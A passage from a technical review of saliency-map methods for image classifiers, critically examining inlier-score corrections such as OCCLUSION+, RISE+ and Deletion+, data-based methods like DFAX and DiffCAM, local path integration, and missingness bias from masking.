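| Head | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| Reeds | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.695 |

OCCLUSION+ ranks the reeds above the head, although hiding them changed the output by only 0.02. To see why, write $p_j$ for the output on the masked image and $s_j$ for its inlier score:

$$p(c\mid I)-p_js_j=\big(p(c\mid I)-p_j\big)+p_j(1-s_j)$$

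The first term is the ordinary OCCLUSION score. The second term grows as the masked image becomes less like the training data. Among masked images with the same inlier score, it is largest where the classifier's output stayed high, so it adds most to regions whose removal barely changed the output.

Multiplying by an inlier score can only reduce the classifier's output, so it can correct an output that is too high but worsens one that is too low. In the first section's invented example, the grey square over the heron's legs gave an output of 0.75, where the lost evidence alone would have left 0.60. An inlier score of 0.8 would correct this, since 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. But the square over the reeds gave an output of 0.55 instead of 0.78. Any inlier score below 1 would lower the 0.55 further and make the reeds look even more important.

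A better detector would not necessarily help. The earlier classifier, which returns the first of two features that are always equal, is again an example. If we hide each feature of the input (1,1) in turn by setting it to 0, plain OCCLUSION scores the first feature 1 and the second 0, which is correct because the classifier ignores the second. The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) never occur, so a perfect detector gives both an inlier score of 0. OCCLUSION+ then subtracts nothing from the original output and scores both features 1.

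LIME fits a linear model $\ell$ to the classifier's outputs, with weights $\pi_j$ that favour masked images close to the original. Putting the product in place of the output means minimising

$$\sum_j\pi_j\big(p(c\mid P_j)\,s(P_j)-\ell(P_j)\big)^2$$

LIME could also use the inlier score as a true weight, by multiplying $\pi_j$ by the score and leaving the outputs unchanged. For the masked image with an output of 0.6 and an inlier score of 0.25, the linear model would then fit a target of 0.6 with a quarter of the original weight. With the joint probability, it instead fits a target of 0.15 at full weight. The true weight is closer to what someone who distrusts the output would want.

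### What the experiments found

Qiu and colleagues tested the three corrected methods on ImageNet and on Pascal VOC, a smaller collection with 20 classes whose pictures often contain several objects. They report general cases separately from degenerate ones, in which the RISE map fails. The corrected methods did better in general, and RISE+ gained most in the degenerate cases.

A RISE map can fail when the classifier's output barely changes from mask to mask, because the map then mostly reflects where the random masks fell. Suppose a photograph contains so much evidence for "heron" that the output is about 0.95 whatever the mask. Every pixel should get the same score, but RISE divides by the expected number of masks that show a pixel, not the actual number. If 4,000 of 8,000 masks are expected to show each pixel, a pixel visible in 4,050 scores 0.96 and one visible in 3,950 scores 0.94.

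RISE+ would produce a much clearer map of the same photograph. If the inlier score averages 0.7 over the masks that show the head and 0.5 over those that show a clump of reeds, the head gets 0.665 and the reeds 0.475. But all of this contrast comes from the detector, because the classifier's output is the same for every mask. The result would be a saliency map of the detector, not the classifier. It might still happen to show the features the classifier uses, since both models learn from the same images and may well rely on similar features. But the classifier's outputs in this case show only that no half of the picture is necessary for its answer.

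The other results are less consistent, and in some runs OCCLUSION+ had worse localisation scores than plain OCCLUSION. This is unsurprising, because under the formula, hiding a piece of background can raise the background's score even if the classifier's output doesn't change. The lower scores may be only weak evidence against the method, given the earlier doubts about localisation scores.

Qiu and colleagues also introduce a corrected deletion score, Deletion+, to judge the maps. It multiplies the class probability by the inlier score at every step of the ordinary deletion test. In some of the VOC runs, the corrected saliency method worsened the ordinary deletion score but improved Deletion+. Someone who trusts the ordinary score would conclude that the correction had harmed the map.

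One of the VOC results also looks like an error. For the classifier VGG16, the reported Deletion+ score is 0.348, while the ordinary deletion score is 0.098. Multiplying by an inlier score, which is at most 1, can't increase the area, so Deletion+ can't be higher than ordinary deletion if both scores come from the same images. Even if inlier scores were uncapped, they would have to average about 3.5 to produce this difference. The two scores may come from different sets of images, but either way they should not be compared.

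Qiu and colleagues also ran a study with 39 people and report that the corrected maps did better on its cognitive measures. This is some evidence about how people perceive the maps but little evidence that the maps are accurate, because the participants had no more access to the classifier's reasons than the researchers did. Such a result also depends on the choice of pictures. If a study uses photographs on which the ordinary map has visibly failed, a preference for the corrected map shows that the correction can repair failures, not that it improves the typical map.

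The method's slowest step is training the detector before any maps are made, which took 68 minutes for VOC and 144 hours for the much larger ImageNet. Each masked image must then go through the detector as well as the classifier, which adds 8,000 runs per photograph for RISE on ResNet50. Filling the masked regions by diffusion is still much slower. At the 8.6 seconds per fill mentioned earlier, 144 hours would produce only about 60 LIME maps, although the hardware differed. The detector can also be reused for any classifier trained on the same images.

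### Counting the evidence for a class twice

The factorisation calls for $p(d_{\text{in}}\mid P)$, the probability that a masked image fits the training distribution, whatever its class. In Hsu and colleagues' design, that is the role of $g$. The cosine similarity $h_i$ is supposed to behave like the joint probability of the class and $d_{\text{in}}$, so it already contains the evidence for the class. If the detector's best match is the class under study, the product becomes

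$$p(c\mid d_{\text{in}},P)\;p(c,d_{\text{in}}\mid P)=p(c\mid d_{\text{in}},P)^2\;p(d_{\text{in}}\mid P)$$

Suppose two masked images fit the training distribution equally well, each with a probability of 0.8, and the classifier gives "heron" 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other. The joint probabilities are 0.72 and 0.40, a ratio of 1.8. Multiplying the classifier's outputs by these joint probabilities instead of by 0.8 gives 0.648 and 0.20, a ratio of 3.24. This penalizes the second image again for containing less heron, which the classifier's output already reflects. Scaling between the original and plain grey changes these numbers but doesn't remove the problem.

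This exaggerates contrast in a saliency map. Regions that strongly resemble the class become more prominent and regions that weakly support it fade, so the map may look cleaner and concentrate more on the object. That would improve a localisation score without us learning anything new about the classifier. It would also make background evidence harder to see, which is a problem when checking whether a classifier recognises herons by the reeds around them.

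The objection has limits. Cosine similarity only roughly follows a joint probability, so the square in the formula is an idealisation. There is also no double counting when the best match is another class. For example, a masked image that hides the heron and shows a boat may look natural and rightly score highly.

Using $g$, which comes with the same detector, as the inlier score would avoid most of the problem. However, Hsu and colleagues found that $g$ was much less dependable on its own. It did well for networks trained on CIFAR-10 but failed on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. Overfitting seems to have caused the failure, because $g$ recovered when they randomly switched off 70% of the features during training, and then performed about as well as the numerator regularised in the same way. $g$ would probably need similar regularisation on a dataset with 1,000 classes. Comparing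 maps made with $g$ and with $h$ would be worthwhile, since any large difference would show how much of the improvement comes from repeating the class evidence.

### Judging the maps with the same detector

Deletion+ addresses a real flaw in the ordinary deletion test, where a good score may reflect the classifier's unreliability on masked images rather than lost evidence. An overconfident prediction on a nearly blank image also distorts the curve. Multiplying by the inlier score at least brings the curve to zero at the all-grey end, where no evidence is left.

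RISE+, OCCLUSION+ and LIME+ make their maps with the same detector that Deletion+ uses to score them. This is a problem because these methods tend to rank highly the pixels whose removal lowers the inlier score. Deletion+ then removes those pixels first and multiplies by the inlier score, which has fallen. A hypothetical pair of deletion curves shows how a map can gain from this.

| Pixels removed | Map A: output | Map A: inlier score | Map B: output | Map B: inlier score |
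|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.0 |
| 25% | 0.35 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 75% | 0.02 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 0.01 | 0.0 | 0.01 | 0.0 |

Deletion guided by Map A removes the classifier's evidence faster, giving an ordinary deletion score of 0.22 compared with 0.27 for Map B. Deletion guided by Map B more quickly produces images that the detector rates as unlike the training data, and its Deletion+ score is better, at 0.16 compared with 0.20 for Map A. The two scores disagreed in the same way in some of the VOC runs. That disagreement doesn't prove that the corrected maps were worse, because the ordinary score has its own bias, but an improvement on Deletion+ alone is weak evidence that they were better.

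Using the same detector in the methods and the test doesn't guarantee a map a good score, because the methods use random masks or sliding squares, while the test removes pixels in a fixed order. Gains on both Deletion+ and ordinary deletion are more convincing than a gain on either alone. Testing with a different detector would help further, although two detectors trained on the same photographs probably share some biases.

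A test that doesn't need a detector would be better still. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* fills the removed patches with generated content and measures how far each explanation method's score is from the score for removing pixels at random. This comparison is useful because a strange fill changes predictions no matter which pixels are removed. A low score is therefore weak evidence for a map if random removal scores almost as low. The metric has to remove whole patches because scattered single pixels are out-of-distribution for its generator, Stable Diffusion.

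### Related and later work

A year later, Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2022) published a refereed version of the work, *Generating Perturbation-based Explanations with Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Data*, with the same three methods. In the new abstract, they claim superior performance "in most cases", which fits the mixed results for OCCLUSION+ better than a claim of general improvement would. They also put more emphasis on RISE's breakdown and how much the correction helps there.

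In the same year, *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) derived a similar product from a different starting point, a set of axioms that a value function should satisfy to respect both the model and the data. It proves that only one function satisfies them. This function replaces hidden features with baseline values, then multiplies the model's output by the probability density of the resulting input. It is robust to tampering with the model's behaviour on inputs that rarely occur, because their density is close to zero and keeps the product close to zero whatever the model returns.

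The two-feature example shows a drawback of this robustness. With (0,0) as the baseline, the product is 0 × 0.5 = 0 when both features are hidden and 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 when both are visible. It is 0 when only one is visible, since (1,0) and (0,1) have zero probability. Each feature therefore gets a Shapley value of 0.25. The classifier $2x_1-x_2$ gets the same values, so in this example the explanation distinguishes the two programs no better than the conditional average does.

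Other methods modify earlier steps and leave the combining step unchanged. POMELO (Ademi and Noppel, 2026) extends LIME by changing how it generates masked inputs, and *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) recalibrates the classifier's outputs.

The most recent work to combine a measure of unfamiliarity with saliency maps changes the problem. Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, want usable maps for photographs that are unfamiliar before anyone masks them, such as birds from a collection that the classifier never saw. They build on methods that divide the image into regions and add one region at a time, always the one that most improves an objective. To this objective they contribute a confidence score:

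1. Add random noise to the classifier's weights in each layer. The noise is in proportion to the spread of the layer's weights, and stronger if the image's features lie far from the average of the training images.
2. Run the noisy classifier and measure, for each layer, how large the gradient of the output is. A large gradient means that small changes would alter the output, which they take as a sign of uncertainty.
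3. Repeat this with fresh noise and average the results, which gives one number per layer.
4. Calculate how far this list of numbers is from the lists for training images. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much each number normally varies and for which of them vary together.
5. Scale the distances in the batch so that they run from 0 to 1, and subtract each from 1.

The last step resembles Qiu and colleagues' scaling, but the reference points are the least and most unusual members of the batch, so the same candidate can get a different confidence in different batches. The confidence is also only one term in a weighted sum. For classification, the other three terms reward regions that are not redundant, that match the class, and that matter jointly. The method does not multiply the classifier's output by the confidence, so a region with low confidence can still enter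 the map if it scores well on the other terms.

The method doesn't require training a detector, but it needs access to the classifier's weights and gradients, and to statistics of its training images. Gupta and colleagues cite a guarantee that adding regions greedily achieves at least 63% of the best possible objective value. The guarantee requires that adding a region never lowers the objective and that the gains shrink as the set of regions grows. They state that their objectives have both properties, but it is hard to see why the confidence term should, since adding a region could make a partly hidden image more unusual.

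They tested the method on a classifier of 200 bird species trained on the CUB collection, and on GroundingDINO, an object detector. They measured the deletion score and the insertion score, which is the area under the curve of class probability as regions are revealed in order of saliency. A higher insertion score is better. The table gives the results for one of their ways of dividing the image, with the earlier method's score before each arrow and theirs after it.

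| Task and images | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, CUB birds | 0.725 → 0.737 | 0.0272 → 0.0266 |
| Classifier, birds from another collection | 0.523 → 0.556 | 0.0170 → 0.0163 |
| Classifier, objects that are not animals | 0.311 → 0.349 | 0.0256 → 0.0256 |
| Classifier, distorted CUB birds | 0.368 → 0.380 | 0.0176 → 0.0173 |
| Detector, COCO photographs | 0.351 → 0.373 | 0.0725 → 0.1256 |
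| Detector, CIFAR-100 | 0.086 → 0.124 | 0.0276 → 0.1054 |
| Detector, iNaturalist | 0.095 → 0.103 | 0.0349 → 0.0582 |
| Detector, distorted COCO photographs | 0.044 → 0.088 | 0.0300 → 0.0258 |

For the classifier, the gains are consistent but small, and Gupta and colleagues give no error bars. For the object detector, insertion improved every time, but deletion got worse in three of the four rows and nearly quadrupled on CIFAR-100. When the image was divided another way, deletion got worse in all four. Deletion may have worsened because the earlier method's objective directly rewards regions whose removal harms the detection, and adding another term dilutes this reward. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and leave it to future work. They also write that insertion more than doubled on CIFAR-100, but the increases in their table are 45% and 90%.

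The paper presents the low insertion scores on unfamiliar images as evidence that earlier maps fail there. This is doubtful, because the score also depends on how confident the classifier is to begin with. A classifier trained only on bird species has no right answer for a sweet pepper, one of the paper's test images, and if its highest probability is low, even a perfect map will have a low insertion score. Comparing two methods on the same images avoids this difficulty, but the older problem remains that both insertion and deletion run the classifier on partly hidden pictures. The confidence score does not correct those outputs.

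## Using real training images instead of masked ones

An inlier score is necessary only when a method runs the classifier on masked images. A method can avoid masking by using contrasts already in the training data. For example, some photographs show reeds without a heron and others show a heron on bare mud. Comparing them may reveal what separates "heron" from other classes.

*Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) did this for tabular data, with a method called cohort Shapley. To estimate the output when only some features are visible, it averages the model's outputs over a cohort of real records that resemble the one under study in those features. It then calculates Shapley values from these averages. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) points out that the cohort is never empty, because it always includes the record under study.

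Like the conditional average, a cohort average can give credit to a feature that the classifier ignores. *Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) lists this among the properties of cohort Shapley, and adds that the method can explain a proprietary program using only a record of its predictions. The method is harder to apply to photographs, because under a strict definition of similarity the cohort would shrink to the photograph itself once a handful of pixels had to match. The user can choose a looser definition, but the scores depend on that choice.

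### Li and Ting's definition of a valid attribution

Li and Ting make the preference for real data a formal requirement. They assume that the classifier's training set, the image $x^*$ to be explained and a dataset $X$ available to the explainer are independent samples from one distribution $P$. An attribution gives each feature $s$ a score $I(x^*,s\mid X)$ for how much that feature's value influenced the classifier towards its prediction. The explainer must build the scores directly from $X$, and a score is valid if and only if $P$ supports it.

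In practice, they treat this requirement as a ban on synthetic inputs. LIME fails because it fits its linear model to masked images. The usual sampling version of SHAP fails because it combines parts of the target image with parts of other images. DLIME, a variant of LIME, passes because it clusters the training data and fits its linear model to the real examples in the target's cluster. Shapley values would also pass if the classifier were retrained for every combination of visible features, but that is impractical for images.

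The definition doesn't specify when $P$ supports a score. For example, a pixel's average brightness over $X$ uses only unmodified data, but it doesn't measure the pixel's influence on the classifier. Avoiding synthetic inputs is therefore not enough to make an explanation valid, even by Li and Ting's own wording, and they provide no separate test of influence.

### DFAX compares two densities at each pixel

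Their method, Distributional Feature Attribution eXplanations (DFAX), splits the dataset by the classifier's predictions. One group, $X_{y^*}$, contains the images with the same predicted class as the target, and the other contains the rest. The score of pixel $s$ is the difference between two density estimates:

$$I(x^*,s\mid X)=K^s(x^*\mid X_{y^*})-K^s(x^*\mid X\setminus X_{y^*})$$

$$K^s(x^*\mid X)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}e^{-\gamma(x^*_s-x_s)^2}$$

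The estimate $K^s$ is high if many images in the group have nearly the same value as the target at that pixel. A larger $\gamma$ requires a closer match.

An invented dataset has eight photographs with the same framing, and the classifier labels four of them "heron". The table gives brightness in standard deviations from the pixel's mean. With $\gamma=1$, a photograph contributes 1 if its brightness equals the target's, 0.37 if it is one standard deviation away and 0.02 if it is two away.

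| Pixel | Target | Predicted herons | Other images | Density, herons | Density, others | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | −1, −1, 0, 1 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Sky | 0 | −1, 0, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0 |
| Boat | 2 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 2 | 0.11 | 0.60 | −0.49 |

For example, the density of the head pixel's brightness among predicted herons is (0.37 + 1 + 1 + 0.37)/4 = 0.68. This brightness is more typical of predicted herons than of the other images, so the pixel scores above zero. The sky is equally typical of both groups and scores zero, while the boat is less typical of predicted herons and scores below zero.

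DFAX never runs the classifier on a new image. It needs only the labels that the classifier gave to the dataset. Li and Ting note that true labels would also work, but the map would then explain the classes in the data instead of any classifier. They call DFAX the first attribution method to work directly from the data distribution, although cohort Shapley was arguably the first.

### Results on digits and clothes

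Li and Ting tested DFAX on ten datasets, two of which contain images. These are MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which has small grey pictures of clothes in the same format. The classifiers were a simple network with 99% accuracy on MNIST and a ResNet with 94% on Fashion-MNIST. For 100 images from each dataset, Li and Ting removed or inserted pixels in order of saliency, filling in missing pixels with random noise. They repeated this 100 times.

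The competitors included DLIME, two other methods that fit linear models to real data (SLISE and MAPLE), and LINEX, which generates artificial neighbours but is designed to give more stable explanations than LIME. The comparison included two versions of DFAX, one using the Gaussian formula above and one using SiNNE, a faster way to estimate density.

| Method | MNIST deletion | MNIST insertion | Fashion-MNIST deletion | Fashion-MNIST insertion |
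|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFAX, Gaussian | 0.1608 | 0.9269 | 0.2299 | 0.4975 |
| DFAX, SiNNE | 0.1535 | 0.9212 | 0.2403 | 0.4454 |
| DLIME | 0.4591 | 0.7128 | 0.2567 | 0.3952 |
| LINEX | 0.5847 | 0.6293 | 0.3565 | 0.4302 |
| SLISE | 0.6456 | 0.6622 | 0.2894 | 0.3166 |
| SHAP | 0.4779 | 0.4794 | 0.3887 | 0.3797 |
| MAPLE | 0.5932 | 0.6137 | 0.3069 | 0.3205 |
| Random order | 0.6351 | 0.6494 | 0.3112 | 0.3119 |

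DFAX's lead is very large on MNIST but much smaller on Fashion-MNIST, especially for deletion. DFAX was also the fastest method on all three datasets that Li and Ting timed, often by orders of magnitude. With a suitable approximation of the kernel, DFAX can summarise each group of images in advance, so the computation needed to explain a new image no longer depends on the size of the dataset.

The test itself runs the classifier on images full of noise. Li and Ting reply that their definition governs how one builds an explanation, not how one evaluates it. That is consistent, but it is odd to let the classifier's behaviour on such images decide which explanation is best if that behaviour is irrelevant to an explanation. Zhu et al. (2026), in *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, report that filling the masked regions with a diffusion model significantly changes how attribution methods are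 judged. Li and Ting also chose $\gamma$ separately for each dataset to get the best insertion and deletion scores on 100 other images. They tuned most of the competing methods in the same way, but for SHAP they only chose between two ways of picking 100 background images.

The maps look sensible. For a handwritten 0, the 100 most salient pixels include part of the hollow centre and parts of the stroke. For images of clothes, they include the gap between trouser legs and the heel of an ankle boot.

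### One pixel at a time

Because DFAX scores each pixel separately, it misses evidence that depends on a combination of pixels. Suppose that two pixels are each black or white with equal probability, and the classifier outputs "yes" when they differ. Neither pixel alone gives any information about the output, so each has the same density in both groups and scores zero, even though the two together determine the output. Edges and textures are patterns of this kind, since a striped animal is still striped if the light and dark stripes swap places.

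The method also assumes that a given pixel means roughly the same thing in every image, which is reasonable for centred digits and clothes. But a heron can appear anywhere in an ordinary photograph, so the brightness of the pixel in row 100, column 50 probably differs little between photographs of herons and other photographs. Li and Ting report no experiments on such photographs. They plan to extend DFAX to groups of features, which could help with textures but wouldn't by itself account for objects appearing in different positions.

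The setting for Fashion-MNIST shows how simple the comparison can become. Li and Ting's search chose $\gamma=0.001$, which makes the kernel so wide that $e^{-\gamma d^2}\approx 1-\gamma d^2$ for values a few standard deviations apart. The score is then approximately

$$\gamma\big[(x^*_s-\mu_o)^2-(x^*_s-\mu_c)^2+\sigma_o^2-\sigma_c^2\big]$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c^2$ are the pixel's mean and variance in the predicted class, and $\mu_o$ and $\sigma_o^2$ are those in the other classes. DFAX is then mostly comparing the picture with the average ankle boot and with the average of the other clothes. This probably explains why the heel stands out, and the classifier enters the calculation only through its labels.

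### Two classifiers with the same predictions

Any two classifiers that assign the same labels to the dataset get identical DFAX maps, even if they compute those labels differently. In the earlier example of two features that are always equal, a classifier that reads only the first feature and one that reads only the second produce the same labels. If $\gamma$ is large enough to distinguish 0 from 1, both features score 1 for both classifiers. Conditional Shapley values also can't distinguish these two classifiers, but DFAX discards more information because it doesn't use the probabilities. If one classifier gave "heron" a probability of 0.99 for an image and another gave it 0.51, they would get the same map as long as their labels matched on the rest of the dataset.

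Two networks that are each right on 99% of a dataset disagree on at most 2% of it, so their density estimates, and therefore their maps, will be nearly the same. If one recognised herons by the beak and the other by the reeds, DFAX could not reveal the difference.

Someone who wants the map to describe the data may accept this, but it makes DFAX a poor tool for finding shortcuts. Its good deletion score on MNIST is some evidence that the MNIST network relies on pixels that separate the classes, because the deletion test runs the actual network. But since this evidence comes from the test, an analyst would have to repeat the test for every new classifier.

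### DiffCAM compares internal features

Comparing a network's learnt features instead of raw pixels reduces the problem of position. *DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses the last convolutional layer of a classifier, which produces a small map for each of $d$ channels. A channel might respond to beaks, and its map $A_k$ shows where in the image it responds. Averaging each map over all positions gives a list $z$ of $d$ numbers that describes the whole image.

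DiffCAM computes this list for the target and for a group of real reference images. It then looks for the weights $w$ that separate the target from the group as far as possible, relative to how much the group varies:

$$J(w)=\frac{(w^\top z-w^\top\mu)^2}{\sum_i(w^\top z_i-w^\top\mu)^2},\qquad w^*=S^{-1}(z-\mu)$$

Here $z_i$ is the list for the $i$-th reference image, $\mu$ is the average of these lists, and $S=\sum_i(z_i-\mu)(z_i-\mu)^\top$ measures their variation. The saliency map is the weighted sum $\sum_k w^*_kA_k$.

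Suppose there are only two channels and they vary independently. The target exceeds the reference average by 2 on a plumage channel whose entry in $S$ is 4, and by 1 on a beak channel whose entry is 0.25. The weights are 2/4 = 0.5 for plumage and 1/0.25 = 4 for the beak. The beak channel dominates the map, even though its difference is smaller, because the reference images vary much less on that channel.

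Grad-CAM builds its map from the same channels but weights each one by how strongly the class score would respond to a small change in it. Li and colleagues illustrate the difference with a student who fails a language test, reading badly but writing as well as those who pass. If the test result is more sensitive to writing than to reading, a gradient method attributes the failure to writing, while DiffCAM attributes it to reading.

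The choice of reference group determines what the map explains. For an image classified as a heron, comparison with all other classes shows why it was classified that way, while comparison with only cranes shows why it wasn't classified as a crane. If the references are other images of the same class, the map shows what is unusual about this one. For handwritten zeros that a network had mistaken for other digits, mostly sixes, DiffCAM highlighted breaks in the loop and stray curves. The number of reference images also affects the map. In the supplement to *DiffCAM*, the map for a photograph of a car highlighted a bridge when the reference was the single most similar image, and the body of the car when the reference group was larger.

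The main experiment measured localisation on 500 ImageNet photographs, each with one labelled box covering less than half of the picture. For each photograph, Li and colleagues used the average features of the 100 most similar classes as the reference group. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the pixels inside the box have the highest saliency. On ResNet-50, DiffCAM scored 0.741, compared with 0.738 for LayerCAM and 0.727 for Grad-CAM. On Inception-v3, the scores were 0.794, 0.792 and 0.726. On a measure of overlap with the box, LayerCAM beat DiffCAM by 0.001 on ResNet-50 and matched it on Inception-v3. With 500 images and no error bars, DiffCAM and LayerCAM are effectively tied. Li and colleagues claim only that DiffCAM was competitive in a removal test on 1,000 photographs.

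The advantage was clearer on chest X-rays. For pneumonia, DiffCAM scored 0.492 on the same precision-recall measure, compared with 0.467 for Grad-CAM, the best competitor. For collapsed lungs, the scores were 0.093 and 0.076, so neither method located the damage well. The method suits this task perhaps because healthy lungs are a natural reference group and doctors want to know how a patient's lungs differ from them.

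These results concern where the features differ, which may not be what decided the prediction. DiffCAM doesn't use the classifier's final layer, which converts the channels into class scores. In the supplement, randomising this layer left the map unchanged, while randomising the earlier layers changed it a great deal. Li and colleagues take this as confirmation that the maps reflect the model. The maps do reflect the model's features, but if the final layer gave the beak channel no weight and scored herons by a reed channel instead, DiffCAM would still give the beak its full weight.

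Inverting $S$ may be another weakness. ResNet-50 has 2,048 channels, but 100 reference points can vary in at most 99 independent directions, so $S$ has no inverse if it is estimated from those points alone. Li and colleagues add a small constant to its diagonal to stabilise the calculation, but that constant would set the size of the weights in every direction where the references don't vary. Estimating $S$ from many training images, which they also suggest, would reduce the problem.

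### Local path integration and its blended images

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2023), in *Local Path Integration for Attribution*, do use the classifier's outputs, through its gradients. They extend integrated gradients, which explains the difference between the outputs on an image $x$ and a reference image $x'$. That method moves in a straight line from $x'$ to $x$ and adds up the response of the output $F$ to each pixel along the way:

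$$\phi_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The usual reference is a black image. The difference between the photograph and the reference, $x_i-x'_i$, is then zero at every black pixel in the photograph, so a heron's black crest could never count as evidence. A later method, expected gradients, uses random training images as references and averages the results, but Yang and colleagues find that it often overstates the importance of the background.

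Yang and colleagues also give an example of how a distant reference can affect the scores. Their function equals $x_1+3x_2$ when both inputs are at most 1, and $3x_1+x_2$ when both exceed 1. At the point (1.5, 1.5), the output is three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$, but integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives them scores of 2.5 and 3.5. They call this misleading. One could also say that the scores correctly explain the change in output from (0, 0), since $x_2$ contributed more to it. A reference near (1.5, 1.5) gives the 3 to 1 ratio that someone would want if they were interested in how the function behaves around this input.

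Local path integration therefore takes its references from real images that the classifier treats similarly:

1. Run the classifier on the training images and record its raw class scores.
2. Group the images into clusters with similar scores.
3. Divide each cluster into smaller ones and keep the real image closest to the centre of each, with a weight for how many images it represents.
4. For a new photograph, find its cluster and draw references from the images kept there.
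5. For each reference, pick a random $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, calculate the gradient at that point on the line, and average the results.

The references are real images, but because $\alpha$ is random, practically every gradient is computed at an artificial blend of a reference and the target. At $\alpha=0.5$, the blend resembles a double exposure, with a heron and a pelican each at half strength. Blends have no grey patches or hard-edged holes, and they look almost normal when $\alpha$ is close to 0 or 1, but a training set of ordinary photographs would hardly ever contain one with $\alpha$ near 0.5. The problem is smaller for the classifiers that do train on blended images. Yang and colleagues don't weight the blends by anything like an inlier score.

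The "local" neighbourhoods are also large. There are nine clusters for the classifier VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34, so a cluster covers more than 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes on average. The example with two inputs requires both to lie in a region where the network behaves as one linear function, which is very unlikely for two images from such a cluster.

The experiments used all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and filled removed pixels with a mean value. The scores are relative to the output on the original photograph.

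| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.227 | 0.356 |
| Plain gradient | 0.418 | 0.487 | 0.204 | 0.175 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
| Expected gradients | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| Local path integration | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.175 | 0.257 |

The comparison with expected gradients is the most informative, because both methods used 20 real references and differed mainly in how they chose them. Choosing local references improved the insertion score noticeably and the deletion score very little. The plain gradient has a much better deletion score on ResNet-34 than Yang and colleagues' method, although they write that their method consistently outperforms the others. *Towards credible visual model interpretation with path attribution* (2023) warns that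 methods of this family can produce counter-intuitive maps despite their mathematical guarantees.

### Data, labels and access

| Method | Images | Labels | Access to the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFAX | A dataset from the training distribution, with objects in similar positions | The classifier's prediction for each image | None beyond those predictions |
| DiffCAM | A reference group that suits the question | Only if needed to choose the group | Feature maps of the last convolutional layer |
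| Local path integration | The training images, or a large sample | None | Raw class scores and gradients |

DFAX suits an outsider who has a company's past predictions but can't run its classifier. If the company retrains the classifier, the outsider needs new predictions before making new maps. DiffCAM also works on networks that were trained without labels and have no classes to predict, such as DINO, because it needs only their features. It assumes any classifier built on those features is linear. Local path integration needs one pass over the training images for each classifier. In the experiment, each map then took 20 gradient calculations.

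None of these methods works well for someone who can only submit ordinary photographs and see the predicted labels. DFAX would run, but its densities would blur because objects appear in different positions across the photographs. DiffCAM and local path integration need access to the network's internals.

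## Measuring and correcting the classifier's errors on masked images

DFAX and DiffCAM avoid masked images, but neither shows how the classifier's final scores depend on a particular region. Finding that out usually requires hiding the region and running the classifier. A researcher can still hide it with a plain fill, measure the errors this causes in the classifier's outputs over many images, and then correct them.

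### Missingness bias as a change in class frequencies

Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, measured missingness bias by comparing how often a classifier predicts each class on ordinary and on masked images. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, use the same measure:

$$\text{bias}=\sum_c q_c\,\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

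Here $p_c$ and $q_c$ are the shares of ordinary and masked images, respectively, that the classifier assigns to class $c$. The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of frequencies, which is zero if they are equal and grows as they differ more. If a classifier splits ordinary brain scans 50/50 between "healthy" and "tumour" but splits the masked copies 80/20, the bias is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

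The bias can be much larger with 1,000 classes. In Agarwal and Nguyen's experiment with LIME, the classifier labelled 20.5% of the grey-filled images as jigsaw puzzle, maze or hen-of-the-wood. If those three classes made up 0.3% of predictions on the original images, the increase in their share alone implies a bias of at least 0.69 nats.

The measure does not detect errors that cancel out. If masking changed some predictions from heron to crane and an equal number from crane to heron, the class frequencies would stay the same and the bias would be zero. The measure also leaves out changes in confidence that don't change the top class, such as a fall from 0.95 to 0.55, although such changes may make up most of a saliency map.

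It can even show a bias when the classifier has made no avoidable mistake. Suppose 60% of scans are healthy and a mask hides everything. The best guess for every scan is then "healthy", so an ideal classifier has a bias of ln(1/0.6) = 0.51 nats, which is larger than the faulty classifier's bias above. Averaging the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its top classes would avoid this problem, because an ideal classifier would give "healthy" a probability of 0.60 for every scan.

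In an example from Sridhar and colleagues, a vision transformer correctly found a tumour in a complete brain scan, but its answer changed to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant parts of the scan. The new answer was clearly wrong, because the tumour was still visible. Masking skewed the answers towards "healthy" over many scans, even when the masks spared the central patches most likely to contain a tumour. A saliency map made from these answers would present the irrelevant parts as evidence of a tumour.

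*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* reports similar errors from blacking out pixels. The outputs shifted towards unrelated classes, and the classifiers made worse use of the pixels still visible. LIME's maps became inconsistent and indistinguishable from random ones.

### Calibration under masking

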